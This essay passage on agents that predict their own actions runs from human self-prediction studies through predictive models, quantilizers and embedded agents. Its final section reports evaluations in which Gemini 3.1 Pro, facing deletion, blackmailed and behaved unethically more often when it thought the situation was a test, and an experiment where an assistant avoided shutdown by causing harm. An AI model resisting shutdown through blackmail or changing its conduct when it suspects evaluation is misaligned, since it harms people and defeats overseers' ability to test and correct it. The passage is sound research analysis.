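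Judging by the 4%, the forecasts were far too optimistic about what people would have done if nobody had asked them to predict. But making the forecast removed 27 of the 45 percentage points of error. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". The other 18 points remained, so 49% still wasn't a fixed point as a forecast for the group.

Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect. Most of the experiments compare the behaviour of people who were asked what they intend or expect to do with that of people who weren't. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

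*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with 54,985 participants. On average, asking people a question about their intentions or future behaviour increased the behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30). If the behaviour followed a bell curve, the average person who had answered a question would do more of it than about 59% of those who hadn't. The published results showed signs that small studies with weak effects had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.15.

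| Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for predictions | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Asked for intentions | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.28 |
| In the laboratory | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| In the field | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Health behaviour | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| Risky or undesirable behaviour | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |

Prediction questions seem to work better than intention questions, but the direct comparison wasn't statistically significant. Asking had a smaller effect on difficult behaviour and after longer delays. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main explanations of the effect, including the idea that people change their behaviour to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves.

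A 2020 meta-analysis limited to health, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found smaller effects. They averaged 0.14 for students and only 0.05 for non-students, who made up about 69,000 of the participants. The effect was clearer for physical activity (0.21) than for drinking (0.03) or attending screening (0.04). Individual studies can look more impressive. The trial report *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one in which asking about drinking was associated with an 18% fall in alcohol consumption a year later.

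These results help Procrastinate only modestly. If predicting that he would write the review raised his chance of writing it by 12 percentage points, as in the exercise study, his chance would go from 30% to 42%, and he should still decline. He would benefit only if his chance was already close to 50%. A review is also harder than most of the tasks in these experiments, and he may not start it for weeks.

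He also predicts that he will fail, whereas the experiments mostly concern behaviour that people approve of and tend to predict they will do. Some studies found that questions made people with negative attitudes toward a behaviour less likely to do it, so asking him could backfire. Most of the experiments also compare groups, so they show that answering a question can change what people do, but not that each person's forecast tends to come true.

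### Felt predictions that work as plans

Yudkowsky made a related suggestion in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), a post about how he copes with expecting the end of the world. He suggests that some thoughts that feel like predictions of our own behaviour work as plans that guide it. Someone who thinks "I will stay sane" may be giving herself a script to follow. If so, she can change it without deceiving herself, because it was never a belief based on evidence.

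On this view, Procrastinate could picture himself sitting down to write on Tuesday morning while still believing that he has only a 30% chance of finishing. The picture might help him start, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast and agree to the review because he could now "see" himself writing it. Yudkowsky's scripts needn't be beliefs, unlike Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs, which are meant to be both intentions and true beliefs.

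One reader asked whether this solved the technical problem of how an agent should reason about predictions of itself. Others replied that it was a personal mental technique, like deciding in advance how to respond when a certain thing happens. That seems right. The suggestion may help someone who already knows which of her thoughts are plans and which are forecasts, but it gives no rule for telling them apart. It also leaves open what probability Procrastinate should use when he decides whether to agree. If the new script makes him more reliable, he should raise his forecast, but only by as much as the script changes what he does.

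## Can an agent act by predicting its own actions?

A procrastinator can picture himself writing on Tuesday morning, but he still has to decide to write. Some programs have no separate decision step. They predict what a capable agent would do next, and other software carries out the predicted action.

Designers can train a program to predict each move in a collection of grandmasters' games from the moves before it. To make it play, they give it the moves so far and play the move it predicts. The program then predicts the next move from a record that includes its own moves. Language models write text in much the same way, one word or piece of a word at a time.

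Predicting average players produces average play, so designers often add a goal. In a Decision Transformer, a type of model from 2021, each training record also includes a marker for how well the game went. To get good play, the designers set this marker to "win" and let the model predict the moves that go with it. If *R* stands for success, the model performs act *a* with probability

P(*a* | *R*) = P(*a*) × P(*R* | *a*) / P(*R*)

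The model is more likely to choose an act than the players in the records were if those who chose it succeeded more often than average. P(*R* | *a*) is the kind of conditional probability EDT uses, although the model draws an act at random instead of always taking the best one. P(*R* | *a*) also describes the players in the records, who may differ from the model in what they know and how well they play.

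*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two failures that come from this difference. A model that predicted its training records perfectly would still fail in both ways, so a larger model or more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Treating a guess as knowledge

Suppose there is a prize behind one of four doors. Experts who know where it is always open the right door. The records show which door each expert opened and that the prize was there, but not how the expert knew. A model trained on these records gives each door a 25% chance and picks the third. In the records, the prize was there every time someone opened the third door, so the model then gives a 100% chance that the prize is there, although the real chance is still 25%.

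This mistake is called an auto-suggestive delusion. An expert's choice is good evidence about the prize because her knowledge led to it, but no such knowledge led to the model's choice. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". Because people who name an author usually know who it is, the model then treats the name as something a knowledgeable person wrote and continues as if Maxwell were the author.

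The model goes wrong by applying the experts' track record to itself, like the program that set its own barometer and then went out without a coat. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) avoids this mistake because opening a door doesn't move the prize. Evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't require the mistake either. An EDT agent that knew it was guessing would use the success rate of people who guess, which is 25%.

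Douglas and colleagues deliberately produced the delusion with a padlock game, in which a player flips 15 switches, one at a time, to match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. The experts in the training records knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the first ten digits. It therefore learned that the last five switches were always set correctly once a player had finished with them.

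The experimenters then trained the model further on games in which a model had chosen the moves, with failures labelled as failures. They measured the delusion by how inaccurately the model forecast whether the lock would open. The score fell from 1.39, equivalent to giving each true outcome a 25% chance, to 0.18, equivalent to giving it an 84% chance. The model had become much better at recognising failure, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random moves opened about one lock in 2,000, so the experts' records had still taught the first model something useful.

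### Expecting to play as badly as everyone else

The model can also fail by misjudging its own future moves. Suppose a two-step plan is worth 10 if the player does the second step well and nothing otherwise, while a safe act is worth 4. In the records, 30% of the players who started the plan did the second step well, so the model values starting it at 3 and favours the safe act. But if it had started the plan, it would have done the second step well, because it would have acted on its prediction of what a successful player does next.

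Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It is as if Professor Procrastinate always finished his reviews but declined one because most professors don't finish theirs.

They illustrate it with a card game. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever she chooses later, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds.

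Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually spoil the sequence later. Those who start with a heart win half the time. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and when the model is asked for a win, it imitates the winners and does the same. It starts with a diamond less often than the random players did, but whenever it does, it chooses two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so.

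The solution is to collect the model's own games, keep the wins, retrain the model to predict those, and repeat. The results below assume that it learns each set of wins perfectly.

| Who chooses the cards | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| The random players | 50% | 38% |
| The model, asked for a win | 33% | 67% |
| After retraining once | 50% | 75% |
| After retraining twice | 67% | 83% |
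| After retraining three times | 80% | 90% |

The model wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible policy in any finite game with a fixed number of moves that ends in success or failure. The starting policy must give every act some chance, because the model can't learn from an act it never tries.

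The two failures need different training data. To make the model choose more diamonds, the designers can train it only on its wins. For the game with the prize behind the door, they also have to include its failed attempts, because records of only its successes would look just like the experts' and would teach the same delusion. Training the model on all its own moves without marking which games succeeded would not change how it plays, because its moves already match its forecasts.

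In a second experiment, the experimenters trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They then asked it for wins against an opponent who moved at random, and trained it further on 10,000 of its own games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. The incoherence score measures how far the model's moves when asked for a win differ from its moves when not asked.

| | Average score, moving first | Average score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
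|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a win | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| After further training | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| After a second round | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The model's play improved, but its incoherence fell and then rose again. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the long run. However, the result doesn't show whether the model played better because it had become more coherent.

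Both experiments used tiny models and simple games. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism partly explains why further training on their own outputs, for example with human ratings, makes language models more capable. They also suggest using the failures for safety, by choosing training data that leads a powerful model to underestimate its ability to carry out complex plans. Their results imply that this safeguard would weaken if anyone later trained the model on its own outputs.

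### Forecasts that work as goals

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, makes self-prediction a basic part of how an agent acts. The agent predicts the sensations it would have if things went well, then acts to make those predictions come true. These predictions take the place of a separate list of things it wants. For example, an animal that predicts a body temperature of 37°C moves into the sun when it gets cold.

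The animal could also remove the mismatch by changing its forecast, but then it would expect to be cold, and it would freeze. The theory therefore works only if some forecasts resist contrary evidence, and these serve as the agent's goals. Because they resist evidence, they are unreliable as information, like Procrastinate's picture of himself writing.

Douglas and colleagues describe active inference, in the kind of problem they study, as equivalent to maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from a starting distribution. The starting distribution gives the probability of each act before the agent takes its goals into account. Under this rule, the agent performs act *a* with a probability proportional to

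P₀(*a*) × e^(*u*(*a*)/β)

where P₀ is the starting distribution, *u* is the reward, and β sets how heavily the agent is penalised. Suppose an agent has a habit that it follows 90% of the time, and the alternative is worth 2 more. With β at 1, it chooses the alternative 45% of the time. With β at 0.5, it does so 86% of the time.

In the simplest definition from Demski's informal post *Steam*, the steam behind a plan is the agent's own probability that it will carry the plan out. Someone who resists a cookie gains evidence that she is the sort of person who resists cookies, which gives her plan to resist them more steam. In a second definition, steam is whatever moves these probabilities away from their starting values, and an agent has only a limited amount of it.

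The clearest example of the second version is a quantilizer, an agent that can depart only so far from its starting distribution over plans. A simple quantilizer ranks plans by a proxy for their value and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was at the start, which limits how much harm a misleading proxy can do.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. The proxy is right about 999 of them, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other plan is worth −100, but the proxy ranks it first.

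| The agent picks at random from | Chance of the disaster | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| The top half | 0.2% | 7.3 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 8.4 |
| The top 1% | 10% | −1.0 |
| The top plan only | 100% | −100 |

Optimising a little is better here than not optimising, but optimising fully is the worst thing the agent can do. Demski writes that "full steam" is rational in the classical sense, but that we may never want it. Deciding where to stop is difficult because the best stopping point in this example depends on how bad the disaster is, and an agent that knew that could avoid the disaster. The protection from stopping early also depends on disasters being rare in the starting distribution.

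Retraining can remove this protection. If designers use the plans a quantilizer picks as its new starting distribution and apply the 10% rule again, the agent picks from the original top 1%. After a third round, the disastrous plan is the only one left. Each round stays within the limit, but together they make the disaster 1,000 times as likely. The retraining that teaches the card player to choose diamonds works the same way, so it is safe only if success in the records is what the designers want.

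*Steam* also gives an everyday example of predictor-policy incoherence. An agent that is good at puzzles but doesn't think so will avoid them, give up early and plan for failure. If it notices these habits, it becomes more convinced that it is bad at puzzles. An agent that knows it is good at puzzles but doesn't know that it knows can fall into the same pattern, because it expects its future self to give up. Demski suggests that willpower may be largely a matter of trusting oneself. Too much trust can also cause problems, because an agent that is certain it will do something later can always put it off. Demski thinks a limited supply of steam would prevent this, but calls these links speculative and doesn't give the mathematics behind them.

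### An agent that belongs to the world it predicts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more exact account of an agent that predicts itself. The agent has one set of beliefs about both its surroundings and its own behaviour. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a complete rule for what the agent will do and what it will observe in response. The agent updates its probabilities for these universes after each observation and each of its own actions. It then chooses using the EDT formula.

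An agent can learn something about other agents from its own action. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory (CDT), defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other copy does, so both defect.

Now suppose a program gives probability *b* to its opponent being a copy. If the opponent isn't a copy, it cooperates with some probability *c*. Under EDT, the two options are worth

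cooperating: 2*b* + 2*c*(1 − *b*)

defecting: *b* + (1 + 2*c*)(1 − *b*)

If the program assigns probability *b* to its opponent being a copy, cooperating is worth 2*b* − 1 more than defecting, so the program should cooperate if *b* is more than 50%.

Meulemans and colleagues show how two copies could become this sure by playing repeatedly. Suppose each starts out only 10% sure that the other is a copy. Both defect, and each matching move makes them surer, because an unrelated program would probably have moved differently by now. If, by their prior beliefs, an unrelated program had a 25% chance of defecting in every round so far, each is now 31% sure. Once that chance falls to 10%, each is 53% sure, and both cooperate from then on. But if it never falls below about 11%, they defect forever.

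Two identical programs can therefore end up with either 2 or 1 per round, depending on what they believed at the start. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability that other agents are similar, because the description of a universe with two copies is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. That seems reasonable, but a program trained on ordinary data may not start with such a high probability.

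Both results are examples of a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to other agents' actions. Those beliefs must also correctly predict everything that actually happens. A Nash equilibrium leaves out any link between the players' actions. An embedded equilibrium is a subjective embedded equilibrium in which all the agents also know each other's policies and use the same method to work out what would have happened if one of them had acted differently.

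Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents who play repeatedly get as close as we like to a subjective embedded equilibrium, if they can see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. The proof needs two further assumptions. The first, a "grain of truth", is that each agent gives some probability to the universe it is in. This is hard to guarantee, because that universe includes the agent itself and other agents who are predicting it. Adding a policy to one agent's list of possibilities can change what that agent does, and the other agents' lists may then lack the new behaviour. The list has to include the best policies of agents who use that same list, which makes it a fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues show that such lists exist, using the reflective oracles that Fallenstein and colleagues introduced and an alternative of their own, but both are mathematical ideals, not practical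 programs.

The second assumption, a "grain of uncertainty", is that the agent gives every sequence of acts and observations a probability above zero. As in the five-and-ten problem, the EDT formula needs this to assign a value to an act that the agent is almost certain not to perform.

Some versions of the agent plan only a few steps ahead and rely on a forecast of their own behaviour after that. In the example with the plan worth 10, a program that looks one step ahead picks the safe act if it expects to do the second step as badly as everyone else. One that looks two steps ahead works out the best second step and starts the plan. Once it has learned to expect that it will plan two steps ahead, it in effect looks four steps ahead, and so on. Under further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that even one-step planners eventually plan as well as an agent with no limit on how far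 ahead it can look.

This design is in tension with the four-door example. The agent that cooperates with its copy and the model that opens the third door both treat their own choice as evidence about something they don't cause. The model is wrong to do so because nothing connects its guess to the prize, whereas the agent and its copy run the same program. FDT builds this distinction into its causal diagram. Like Schwarz, Meulemans and colleagues want to avoid FDT's supposition that a program returns a different output, so their agent supposes that it lives in a different universe.

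But their measure of similarity doesn't make the distinction because, as they acknowledge, it detects any link in the agent's beliefs between its policy and its surroundings, even one between quite different things. The agent has to learn from experience which links are real. If it opens doors often enough, it will find that its guesses are right only a quarter of the time.

An agent that predicts its own actions can't learn from experience about acts it avoids, just as Procrastinate learns nothing from reviews he declines. It may believe, for example, that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any policy without random choices, in any environment without random events, some beliefs would make the agent keep to that policy, so it can predict everything that happens to it and still do badly.

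### Are language models self-predictors?

An online essay from 2026 proposes that current language models are already agents of roughly this kind, because training pushes them to model what users expect of them, and so to model themselves. The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. For example, "I will pick up the glass" is an action if believing it leads the system to pick up the glass. A goal is something the system expects to happen only because of its own actions. On this view, a language model's behaviour comes entirely from prediction, with no separate reward or utility function.

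The definition of an action covers too much. "I will break my diet" comes true partly because the dieter believes it, but we would normally call that belief a cause of his failure, not something he does. The essay raises a related problem, that "I will be hydrated" would also count as an action, and proposes counting only a smallest set of such beliefs through which the system's other beliefs affect the world. This excludes the belief about hydration, but it isn't clear that it excludes the dieter's belief. The definition of a goal leaves out ambitions that someone doesn't yet expect to achieve, such as winning an Olympic medal. The essay suggests treating these as biases that resist evidence, much as active inference does.

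The claim about prediction is harder to assess because in one sense it can't be false. If a model gives a word a 30% chance of coming next, and software then draws the next word at random using the model's own probabilities, the forecast is correct, as it would have been at 3% or 90%. In the notation used for the running app, *f*(*p*) equals *p* for every *p*. The model's training, rather than the accuracy of its forecast, therefore has to explain why it gives the word one probability instead of another.

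That training often includes rewards for good answers. The theorem about retraining suggests that "predictor" and "reward maximiser" may then describe the same behaviour. After enough rounds, the card player predicts that it will choose three diamonds, chooses them and wins every time, so an observer couldn't tell from its play which description is right.

The essay therefore relies on behaviour that seems odd for an agent with stable preferences. Its main example comes from tests in which Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro opportunities to behave unethically. In one scenario, an AI about to be deleted has access to material it could use for blackmail. A language model acting as a judge checked whether Gemini's written reasoning showed that it thought the situation was artificial. In runs where it clearly did, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it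 did overall. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, included for comparison, showed that other models could handle the scenarios as intended.

The researchers also sorted the runs by the situation Gemini seemed to think it was in. According to the essay, Gemini tended to avoid the bait when it suspected a trap, but was more likely to behave unethically when it thought it was in a puzzle or a simulation. When it thought it was being evaluated, it still behaved unethically about 25% of the time. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a small independent project, also found that Gemini's rate of misaligned responses varied with whether it showed awareness of being tested or of an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules.

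These results suggest that Gemini's view of its situation correlates with its behaviour. According to the essay, this is because Gemini works out which story it is in and continues it in the most coherent way. But an agent with ordinary preferences could behave the same way if it cared only about real consequences, since blackmail in a simulation hurts nobody. Gemini might also have learned during training that artificial situations are usually tests of skill, where the aim is to complete the task by any means available. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers sorted the runs by what Gemini wrote and didn't control what it believed. Attempts to change such beliefs directly in OpenAI's o3 have had mixed effects on its behaviour.

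The essay also cites an experiment in which researchers put an AI assistant in a scenario where it could avoid being shut down by doing harm. They varied both its goal and the description of what kind of entity it was, and changing the description affected its behaviour about as much as changing the goal. This is stronger evidence that a model's picture of itself matters, because the researchers changed the description themselves, but a model that only follows instructions might also respond to both changes.

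A more direct test would be to ask a model what it would do in a given situation, then put it in that situation and compare its behavior with its prediction. The researchers would have to use separate conversations, since a model that could read its own prediction might follow it, as the conformist does.
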